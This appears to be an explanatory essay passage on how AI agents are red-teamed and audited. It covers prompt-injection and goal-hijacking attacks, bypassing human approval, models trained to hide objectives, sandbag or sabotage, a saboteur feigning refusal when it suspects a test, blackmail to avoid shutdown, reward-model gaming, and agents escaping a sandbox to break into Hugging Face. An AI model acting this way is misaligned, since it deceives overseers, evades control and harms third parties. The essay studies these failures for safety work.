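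Microsoft describes its taxonomy as a failure mode and effects analysis of current and expected AI agents. Its researchers interviewed outside developers, consulted teams across the company, and reviewed code and threat models. They also tested some systems, and *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) lists earlier red-teaming among the sources. Microsoft later called the first version largely forward-looking.

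One entry comes close to the storage agent's fault. It covers agents that put their objective ahead of the safety of users or other systems. In its example, an agent that must keep adding records to a database runs low on space and, without anyone attacking it, deletes all the existing records to make room. A storage team that read this might well have asked what else its own agent could delete to tidy up.

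Bryan and colleagues warn that the list is not exhaustive. They also left out failures that agents inherit from the underlying model, unless the agent setting added something new.

### Seven additions after a year of attacks

Microsoft revised its list in June 2026. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* attributes the revision partly to new technology and partly to twelve months of red-teaming deployed agents. Microsoft does not say which additions came from which cause, but its descriptions and the 2025 list are enough to divide them roughly.

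| Added category | What happens | Why it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A plugin, prompt template or other outside component contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour | New technology |
| Abuse of plugins and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) | An attacker exploits the standard ways of connecting agents to tools | New technology |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | A screen that looks harmless to people contains instructions for the agent | New technology, in part |
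| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to belong to the task redirect the agent's final goal | Overlooked |
| Trust escalation between agents | An agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the agent in charge does not check | Overlooked |
| Session context contamination | Information planted early in a long session biases later steps | Overlooked |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | Overlooked |

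The case for new technology is strongest for plugins and MCP. MCP became the usual way to connect models to tools, and researchers published 99 vulnerabilities in related software in 2025. OpenClaw, an open-source system for building agents, appeared in January 2026, and its marketplace soon held 336 malicious plugins.

It is weaker for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Microsoft explains that these agents moved from research into everyday use after the first list, but they already existed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's release of such a feature in October 2024 and research from 2023 on attacks through images. The 2025 list also had an entry for instructions hidden in any data an agent takes in, which on a plain reading includes screenshots. The analysts could have foreseen this category,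 though in April 2025 they had less reason to give it a separate entry.

The failures in the four overlooked categories did not depend on new technology. Long sessions, hidden instructions and teams of agents were all familiar in April 2025, and the first list describes several kinds of multi-agent system. Three of the four were also closely related to categories on that list. Goal hijacking was part of "agent compromise", which Microsoft now thinks was too broad. Trust escalation resembles "agent impersonation", and session contamination resembles "memory poisoning", in which an attacker plants instructions in what the agent stores for later.

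Capability disclosure had no such related entry in the first list. Developers already knew that chatbots could leak their instructions, but in a chatbot the leak is mostly embarrassing. Microsoft does not explain the omission. A likely reason is the rule about inherited failures, which would have excluded the leak unless someone realised that agents made it worse. Agents do make it worse, because an attacker who knows an agent's tools and approval rules can plan around them. Many of the highest-impact attacks in Microsoft's exercises depended on such details, and testers could often get them by asking. The analysts had apparently dismissed a known problem because they assumed it was as minor in agents as in chatbots.

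All seven additions are security failures, and none involves an agent that does damage without an attacker, like the one that emptied its database. This is expected, because red-teamers are hired to attack, but it means a year of exercises tested the safety half of the list much less than the security half. Most of the additions are also new routes to harm rather than new kinds of harm. Bryan and colleagues had listed the possible effects separately, including harm to users, loss of knowledge and effects outside the agent's intended environment, and Microsoft announced no new ones.

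### What Microsoft left out of its account

Microsoft does not disclose how many exercises it ran, how long each lasted or how many agents it tested, and it gives no success rates. Its testers got around human approval, the step at which a person must agree to an action, at "very high frequency", and exploited planted instructions and memory poisoning at "high frequency".

Microsoft does not report the counts behind "high frequency", so readers cannot tell what rate it means or how uncertain that rate is. For example, if testers bypassed human approval in 8 of 10 exercises, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. If they did so in 80 of 100, the range would be about 71% to 87%.

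Microsoft also writes that the exercises confirmed some of its predictions and falsified others, but it does not identify the falsified ones. Evidence that a category hardly ever occurs would be valuable, because a list that only grows becomes harder to use. Microsoft also does not state how often a failure had to occur to be listed.

The failures that testers exploited most often were already on the 2025 list. This supports the original analysis, but not strongly, because testers who work from a list tend to look for what is on it. Microsoft now tells red-teamers to treat the seven new categories as mandatory. Like OpenAI's new launch tests, these checks guard mainly against known failures, so testers still need time for open-ended work. Microsoft calls the taxonomy "a living document" and invites outsiders to report failures it does not cover.

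### A competition with 44 targets

The public competition took nearly the opposite approach. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. UK AISI and leading AI companies sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 models, whose names the organisers hid.

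The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, rules for the agent and a harmful goal for the participant. In one, a medical clerk's assistant must never show a patient someone else's records, and the participant tries to obtain them. The goals fell into four groups: leaking private information, adopting unauthorised objectives, producing prohibited content and taking prohibited actions. An AI system judged each submission, and participants could appeal to human experts.

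Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and caused more than 62,000 policy violations. Every model broke its rules in every scenario it faced. Attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time when they reached the agent through outside data and 5.7% of the time when the participant typed them into the chat. For prohibited actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. An attack that worked on one of the more resistant models often worked on others too. More capable models were not consistently harder to break.

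Dziemian and colleagues report on a later round with 13 newer models. This time an attack counted only if the agent also hid what it had done from the user. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Again, at least one attack succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These models are now old. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for this kind of attack.

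### How a success rate grows with repeated attempts

In the 2025 competition, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, an attack success rate of about 3.4%. Zou and colleagues report an average of 12.7%, probably because they divided by the number of user sessions, each of which can contain several attempts. Readers therefore need to know what counts as an attempt to interpret a success rate.

A low success rate can still mean a large risk, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for the lowest and highest rates from the later round.

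| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 8.5% | 59% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

Real attempts do not follow the formula closely. Participants attacked Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000 times in 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 times per scenario. If every attempt had had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken the model in about 30 scenarios, but they broke it in only 13. Participants did not spread their attempts evenly, which explains some of the gap. Scenarios also differ, and a model may fail often in a few and hardly ever in the rest.

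CAISI found the same pattern when it repeated attacks on five tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached nearly 100%, so at least one task must have resisted most of the repeats. For that reason, CAISI recommends reporting each task separately. An average can also hide differences in severity, since one of the five attacks sent a harmless email and another stole files and demanded a ransom.

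The formula can also be wrong in the other direction, because attackers can improve by studying failed attempts or reusing attacks that worked elsewhere. Zou and colleagues collected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. A single attempt broke between 20% and 60% of the policies, and ten attempts broke nearly all of them on most models.

### What counts as a success

The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. In the later competition, an attack counted only if the model carried out the harmful action and also hid it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and met the rule about hiding it in roughly half of those, so its published rate was 8.5% rather than about 16%.

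*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) compares two ways of judging the same 14,560 agent runs and shows how much the results depend on the judge. The two judges gave similar rates of complete success, at 5.6% and 5.3%. But the first found partial compliance in 2.0% of runs and the second in 7.3%, so the share of runs in which the attack had some influence was either 7.6% or 12.6%.

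A low attack success rate may also have a temporary cause. Bryan and colleagues planted an instruction in an email assistant's memory to forward messages about internal code to an outsider. The assistant forwarded 4 of 10 emails. In the other 6 cases, it had not checked its memory. When the researchers told it to check its memory before replying, which a developer might do to make it more useful, the rate rose above 80%.

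None of these rates covers harms outside the list. In most of the later competition's scenarios, a program compared the agent's actions with the target action. If a participant tried to make an agent hide an urgent email and the agent deleted the user's calendar instead, the attempt would count as a failed attack, and the participant would have little reason to report the deletion. As with the rule of three, more attempts would not make the rates cover such harms.

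A more complete list of harms can make an agent look worse. Suppose red-teamers make 1,000 attempts to cause each of the four harms listed for the storage agent, and 4 of the 4,000 attempts succeed, a rate of 0.1%. Then someone adds "deletes data that another team relies on" to the list, and 600 of 1,000 attempts at that succeed. The overall rate rises to 604 in 5,000, or about 12%, although the agent has not changed. A company that rewards its staff for a low attack success rate gives them a reason not to extend the list.

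A large number of successful attacks may also include little variety. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times. Neither Microsoft nor Gray Swan can calculate what share of all possible failures its testers found, because nobody knows the total. Researchers do know the total when they audit models with deliberately planted flaws.

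### Which harms the benchmarks score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that anyone can run on a new agent. It is cheaper than a competition and tests different models on the same tasks. The main benchmarks for agent safety cover different harms.

| Benchmark | What it scores |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Hijacking through outside data in office, travel, messaging and banking tasks |
| InjecAgent | Hijacking through outside tools, sorted by type of harm |
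| AgentHarm | Whether an agent carries out a user's malicious request |
| WASP and OS-Harm | Attacks on agents that use websites or a computer screen |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Safety risks and failures in a range of interactive settings |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether an agent can complete a suspicious task without alerting automated monitoring |
| ART, from the 2025 competition | Leaks, unauthorised objectives, prohibited content and prohibited actions |
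| Gray Swan's recurring competition | Stolen or destroyed data, compromised systems and unintended payments |

Most of these tests need an attacker or a malicious user, and neither was involved when the storage agent deleted the backup. The competition's "destroyed data" category covers destruction that a participant provokes, so an agent could resist every such attack and still delete old files that other people need.

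Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. Dziemian and colleagues note that defences with a measured attack success rate of zero have failed against attackers who adapted to them. CAISI argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that competitions help fill this gap, because people keep inventing attacks that a fixed test lacks. Gray Swan now writes new scenarios for each round. The AI company Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) that Gray Swan held six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. New scenarios can test for new harms if their writers think of them.

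### Who sets the scope and who sees the findings

Developers have considerable control over how others test their products. Microsoft tested its own approach to agents against its own list. Anthropic proposed the later competition, and several AI companies helped to design its scenarios. The organisers asked for the companies' extra filters to be turned off, so the results apply to the models rather than the products people use. Independent testers can face different limits. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes several organisations that could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

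There are sensible reasons for some of this. A developer knows its system best and can give testers access that outsiders lack. Turning off the filters shows how much protection depends on them. Government institutes also took part in the competitions, which makes it harder for a company to steer the tests away from its weak points. A newer Gray Swan contest, which includes Reflection's Beam model, targets agents together with the software that surrounds them in real use. But none of this helps with a harm that the developer, the institute and the contest's organisers all fail to consider. People who live with the consequences, such as the team with the backup, rarely help to set the scope.

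Exercises are also short. The later competition lasted three weeks, and participants were still finding successful attacks on each model at a steady rate when it ended. Each agent had only one turn to respond, which excluded attacks that build up gradually, such as the session context contamination on Microsoft's list. In a Promptfoo test of GPT-5.2 cited by VentureBeat, the attack success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when attackers could continue over several turns.

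Organisers have responded by running contests more often and paying more. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for the version that opened in October 2026. More rounds should find more attacks, but they are less suited to finding slow harms. For example, Microsoft's 2025 list includes an organisation that gradually forgets how to do its own accounts because an agent does them, which will not happen during a three-week contest.

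The complaint about secrecy is harder to settle. Zou and colleagues keep their benchmark private so that attackers cannot copy the attacks and developers cannot train their models to pass it. Dziemian and colleagues gave each company the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and gave the full data to the British and American institutes. They published 95 attacks, all against one open model, and none of these worked on the closed models. This seems a fair compromise, since publishing a working attack is dangerous and the people who can repair the weakness have the attack.

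Microsoft could publish how many agents it tested, how many exercises it ran, how often each category of failure appeared and how many findings fitted no category. The risk of helping attackers does not justify withholding these counts, because they would give an attacker almost no help. Dziemian and colleagues published attempts, successes and success rates for every model without printing the attacks that worked best. Outsiders could use Microsoft's counts to estimate how likely the next exercise is to find a failure missing from the list.

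## Audits of AI models with deliberately planted flaws

Some researchers plant faults in a model themselves so that they know the total number, which is unknown in a red-team competition. One team trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and a second team tries to find the misbehaviour without knowing what it is. The first team can then mark the second team's report as right or wrong and, over many such audits, calculate recall, the share of planted faults that were found.

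The people who plant the fault know what it is, but it isn't on the auditors' list of harms. These audits therefore test more directly than most experiments whether auditors can find a harm they haven't listed. In the largest set of trials, an automated auditor with the best tool found the fault 58% of the time. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault, so that figure is a poor guide to how often auditors would find accidental faults.

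### A model trained to please its graders

The best-known experiment is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. Its planted flaw involved reward models, which are programs that score an AI model's answers during training in place of human raters. The model gave answers it had learned reward models would score highly, even if those answers were worse for the user, and it hid this aim when questioned.

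Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on an openly available model. It had three stages:

1. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate in them and answers that end by recommending a film.
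2. They trained the model to act on most of these biases, but held five back.
3. They questioned the model in many ways and trained it not to reveal its aim.

In the replication, the model also acted on the five biases that the researchers had held back, so it had learned a general aim rather than dozens of separate habits. The concealment also fitted that aim, because one of the 52 biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training.

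Four human teams investigated the original model, and three identified its aim. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. This suggests that access matters, but the sample is tiny. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%, and the fourth team may have differed from the others in skill or luck.

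Auditors can also learn more from training data in a game like this than in ordinary work. A team that noticed the chocolate could search the data for it and find documents explaining the whole scheme. Developers auditing a real model have its training data too, but it will rarely contain thousands of documents describing an accidental fault.

Auditors without such access can try to get the model to step outside its role as an assistant by asking it to write the user's next message or to continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely. Marks and colleagues found that the first method revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. In the replication, both rates were close to zero after the third stage of training.

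### Automated auditors

People can play this auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a program can start afresh as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes tests of three AI agents that do different parts of an auditor's job.

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden aim of the model from the human trial | 13% of attempts succeeded, or 42% when many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings |
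| Evaluation builder | Write a test for a behaviour that the researchers have named | 88% of runs told models with the behaviour from models without it |
| Red-teamer | Hold hundreds of conversations and pick out anything concerning | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

The evaluation builder had the easiest task because it started with a named harm. The investigator had to work out what was wrong, and a single agent tended to keep pursuing its first idea. As with the human teams, success depended on tools for examining the model's internal workings and searching its training data. Anthropic had also used the same model while developing the investigator, so the success rates of 13% and 42% may be too high.

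The red-teamer produces many transcripts that only might be concerning, and people have to read them all. Because its score is based on only ten behaviours, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one behaviour per version. Some were obvious, such as constant flattery. Others appeared only in certain conversations, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of foreign policy.

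Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on example conversations or on documents that described the behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. With 14 behaviours and four combinations of training, this gave 56 models. The models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of attempts to get them to do so before the training against confession, and in about 2% after the stronger method.

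The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most trials it had one extra tool. Each figure below comes from 896 runs, 16 for each model.

| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Large batches of text fragments for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Large batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
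| Large batches of answers that begin with words chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri, a tool that runs a model through many invented situations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools had a second AI model write up to 100 varied prompts at once. Left to itself, the auditor hardly experimented, and in two thirds of the runs that offered it a text completion tool, it never used it. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped with some models, but none did as well overall as those three. This seems to conflict with the trial by Marks and colleagues, in which the team without access to the model's internals failed, but the auditors in *AuditBench* could not search the training data, and the faults were different.

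How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered as much as which tool the auditor used. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker protection against confession. On models trained on conversations with the stronger protection, it succeeded in 22.2% of runs, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The type of fault also made a large difference. With chat alone, the auditor found a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of agreeing with users who were wrong in only 17. When the auditor could read Petri's results, it found them in 37 and 41 runs, respectively. Petri helped with a fault that shows up over a long conversation, but auditors who read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often. In half of those runs, they asked about ideas taken from Petri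 instead of exploring on their own. Auditors without Petri almost never raised these ideas, such as whether the model wanted to avoid being shut down.

In other runs, the auditor had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model had been given a planted tendency to grow steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but auditors took it for sycophancy, a category they already knew. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A tool that analysed the model's internal activity pointed to programming competitions, but the auditors asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

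Each run ended with up to ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them matched the planted fault. An auditor that made ten different guesses and got one right would therefore succeed with a precision of 10%, although some of the other nine might describe real faults in the original Llama model. Every model in the set had a planted fault, so the trials could not measure how often the auditor would report one in a model that had none.

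### Accusing sound models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at UK AISI and its partners ran a harder game that included models without planted flaws. They studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. A model that seems unable to help with a dangerous task may be released with too few safeguards.

One team trained two models to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on some tests unless the question contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The team also trained three sound models with odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The auditors had 160 person-hours to question all five models, read their answers and examine their internal activity. They caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones, so their recall was 50%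 and their precision 25%.

The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could also train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full ability, but the same training sometimes improved the sound models as well. The auditors classified two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than random guessing would do on average. Taylor and colleagues conclude that developers should use such training to remove possible sandbagging, since that is easier than proving it was there.

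Anthropic had a better result with an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, but not to hide it. A human auditor had two hours to tell these from two sound models, using about 2,100 transcripts per model from an automated auditor. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each sound model.

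The automated auditor's own report exposed only one of the saboteurs. The auditor had usually flagged the other two's sabotage when scoring individual conversations, but this evidence was lost in the averages and the overall summary. For example, if 10 of 2,100 conversations contain sabotage and score 9 out of 10 for bad behaviour instead of 1, the average rises by less than 0.04. The human auditor avoided this problem by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

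Treutlein and colleagues reply that the automated auditor would have caught all three saboteurs if it had compared them with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because all five models in the game, including the sound ones, misbehaved more than the released version did. But the human auditor also knew that he was looking for sabotage, an advantage he would lack with an unlisted harm, and he still missed some evidence. When researchers gave one saboteur the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", it continued, "I plan to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors."

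### How Petri decides what to look for

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, and it is now a standard tool for this work. A researcher begins an audit by writing a seed instruction that describes a situation or behaviour to explore. An AI auditor turns the seed into a plan, then plays the users and simulates the tools in a conversation with the model under test. If a line of questioning is unproductive, the auditor can go back and try another. An AI judge then scores the transcript on dimensions such as deception and sycophancy.

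Petri therefore works from a list of seeds and a list of dimensions. The first release had 111 seeds, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the total to 181, adding subjects such as collusion between AI agents and conflicts between professional duties and ethics. Anthropic's researchers get ideas for seeds from real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They invite outsiders to contribute more because they think a larger and more varied library is more likely to expose unknown failures.

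Seeds confine the auditor more or less closely depending on who writes them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used one seed for each failure the researchers wanted to measure. Each seed was an instruction to invent a new situation for a named failure, and the judge had a separate scoring guide for each failure. An audit like this can find new ways to provoke a known failure, but it will rarely find a new failure. Users can also shorten the lists of seeds and dimensions. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of cheating and misalignment, kept 101 of 173 seeds and 8 of 38 dimensions because the rest were irrelevant or did not separate the models. That made sense for a narrow question, though it would be risky in a general audit.

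Suppose the developers of the imaginary storage agent write a seed for each of their four listed harms. For the seed about legal evidence, the auditor might invent a law firm, a full disk and an impatient manager, and happen to include another team's backup among the files. If the agent then deletes the backup but leaves the evidence alone, the judge will probably still give it a good score.

Petri has general scores for behaviour that seems concerning or bizarre. The human auditor in the sabotage game found many of his best examples by reading the conversations that scored highest for bizarre behaviour. These scores can catch an unlisted harm if it looks strange to the judge, so they are better suited to catching a model that disables a safety monitor than one that tidies up too thoroughly.

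### When training improves only the test

Once an audit has found a fault, developers usually train the model to correct it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, show how this training can spoil the test that found the fault. Anthropic had placed Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by doing something wrong. In one, the model could avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer over an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the wrong action in 22% of cases, averaged over three kinds of dilemma.

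The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses in which it behaved well.

| Training | Bad behaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same material | About 1% |
| A much smaller set in which it advises users on their own dilemmas | About the same as the best result above |

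Training on dilemmas similar to the test cut bad behaviour on the test from 22% to 1%, but did not reduce it on a separate automated audit that covered other situations. The model that had learned to give advice did best on that audit, although its training set was about a twenty-eighth the size of the largest one and much less like the test. Anthropic saw the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

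In this way, a test can greatly overstate how much training has improved a model. Suppose a model behaves badly in 22% of difficult situations, and the rate is the same in the tenth that the test draws on as in the rest. If training then cuts the rate to 1% in the tested tenth and changes nothing elsewhere, the overall rate is still 19.9%. Bad behavior has fallen by 95% in the tested situations but by only about 10% overall.

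Kutasov and colleagues think this makes training on the test risky, because developers become less able to detect a problem that largely remains. They consider it reasonable for narrow faults, such as one trick for getting round a model's rules, where the test covers nearly the whole problem. For broader faults, they recommend keeping some tests separate from training and teaching the model the reasons for good behaviour. They acknowledge that their separate audit covers a finite set of failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, have since described four further failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

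### From planted faults to accidental ones

Planted faults differ from accidental ones in several ways, and not all of the differences make planted faults easier to find.

An auditor in one of these games usually knows there is a fault to find, and so has a reason to keep looking after an hour without results, when an auditor of an ordinary model might reasonably stop. The games also tend to have one fault per model. A real model may have several, and finding one gives an auditor little information about how many remain. If an auditor has a 58% chance of finding any given fault, and a real model has five that are equally hard to find, the chance of finding all five is 0.58⁵, or about 7%, assuming each search is independent.

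Researchers also chose the planted faults, so each was a kind of misbehaviour that someone had already thought of. As in the STRIDE study, recall is measured against a list that experts wrote. Most of the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench*, such as flattery and invented citations, are familiar to anyone who works on AI safety, and probably to the AI auditor. Researchers could make the test harder by using faults from incidents that no one expected.

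Planting a flaw can also leave traces. One model in *AuditBench* gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, and auditors who could only chat with it rarely noticed. With a tool that had the model write user messages, auditors found the flaw in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages in which users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, because its training conversations had featured such people. The auditors had in effect recovered part of the training material, which would be less helpful if the flaw had emerged gradually from ordinary training.

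But the damage from planting a fault can also hide it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined two published sets of models with planted faults. Many had become worse at ordinary conversation, and some repeated themselves. In a group of 19 models, one tool for reading internal activity worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Researchers who test that tool on damaged models may therefore underrate it. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model still behaves like the original apart from its fault, and they offer gentler training methods.

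Taylor and colleagues point out that their models were deliberately made to conceal their abilities, as a malicious developer's might be, and may be harder to catch than models that learned to sandbag by accident. However, their password-based models may have been easier to restore to full ability than a model that holds back for its own reasons.

The researchers mostly accept that the rates do not transfer. Sheshadri and colleagues respond that nobody knows which kind of training best imitates the faults of future models, so auditing tools should be tested on many kinds. Anthropic also has some evidence from real audits, in which its red-teaming agent found several unplanned behaviours in Claude 4, including a tendency for conversations to drift into blissful spiritual language. Such agents can therefore find accidental faults, but nobody can calculate a detection rate without a full list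 of Claude 4's faults.

Failures in these games are probably more informative than successes. If an automated auditor working alone misses two models that don't hide their sabotage, developers have good reason not to rely on it to find subtler flaws.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave well for that reason alone. One of Anthropic's saboteurs did something like this in a simulated conversation where an employee pressed it to release another AI model without permission. In its private reasoning, the saboteur mentioned its hidden goal of sabotage, considered that the request might be a test, and noted that refusing could earn it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused, and a judge that saw only the refusal would have approved.

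Some clues that a model is being tested come from careless staging, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a tool that gives inconsistent results. Anthropic added a check to Petri that makes the auditor rewrite unrealistic messages, and revised the seeds to include more background. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models mentioned that they might be in a test by a median of about 47%. That figure counts only suspicions the models put into words. The changes also made temptations easier for a model to miss among the ordinary details. Some models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, which could easily be mistaken for better behaviour.

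Other clues are part of the test itself. A seed about blackmail needs a secret and someone to threaten, and few office tasks involve both. UK AISI found that better staging mostly removed the first kind of clue, but that models could still reliably tell alignment tests from ordinary work when asked to.

Using real materials makes audits somewhat more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor the instructions, tools and code from real uses of a model. Their measure of how well an audit passes for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on coding tasks did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about earlier results for that fault. Anthropic has since built a similar approach into an add-on for Petri, and has handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit,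 so that no AI developer controls it.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), each audit begins with a record of a real coding session, which the model under test then continues. This makes the audit more realistic. A real session can also contain things that no seed writer would have thought to include, such as a folder that belongs to another team.

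## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. The agents ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for its cloud accounts and internal messaging. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

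OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, since the test measured that ability. Its threat model failed because OpenAI made false assumptions about the test itself, for example that agents working on separate tasks would not communicate. From late May, staff saw signs that some of these assumptions were false, but they treated each sign as an isolated fault.

The two main accounts, both published on 26 August, are OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second examines what the agents did and why, and was written on behalf of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

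### What the isolation was for

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a program with a particular weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability, and relied on a sandbox to isolate the agents. Most of the agents behind the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale, played a smaller part.

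OpenAI lists three risks that the network controls addressed: uncontrolled traffic out of the environment, connections to prohibited destinations, and too little information about what a model had done on the network. The agents had no direct internet connection, but many tasks need ordinary software packages, so OpenAI let agents fetch them from an internal service that could download them from the internet. OpenAI says the controls balanced security against usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time.

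According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had "tested and validated" this sandbox, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service. The post does not describe the tests. The sandbox could have passed tests that ran one agent at a time, or that covered only published flaws, and still have been open to the July escape.

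### Four assumptions

| Assumption | What happened | Place in the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in separate runs would not communicate | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages through the package service | Unlisted. None of the three risks concerns contact between agents |
| The shared package service was not a route out | Agents reached the internet through it in May and again in July | Listed but poorly covered. Uncontrolled traffic was on the list, but the protection depended heavily on one service |
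| A test could not harm third parties | Agents broke into Hugging Face and misused accounts and software on other companies' platforms | Excluded by assumption. The harm could occur only if the sandbox failed |
| Impossible tasks were harmless | Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for other ways to pass | Unlisted. OpenAI treated broken tasks as a fault in the test, not as a source of danger |

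OpenAI's report describes the controls but not the threat model behind them, so the last column is inferred. The second row is the most debatable. The designers evidently expected the service to only deliver packages, which would make this another danger excluded by assumption. But in late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission, which gave the company evidence against that assumption.

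OpenAI intended most of its agents to work in isolation. However, many runs used the same package service with the same login details, and the service was not designed to keep its users apart. Agents therefore made the first message board without breaking in, by leaving files where other agents could find them.

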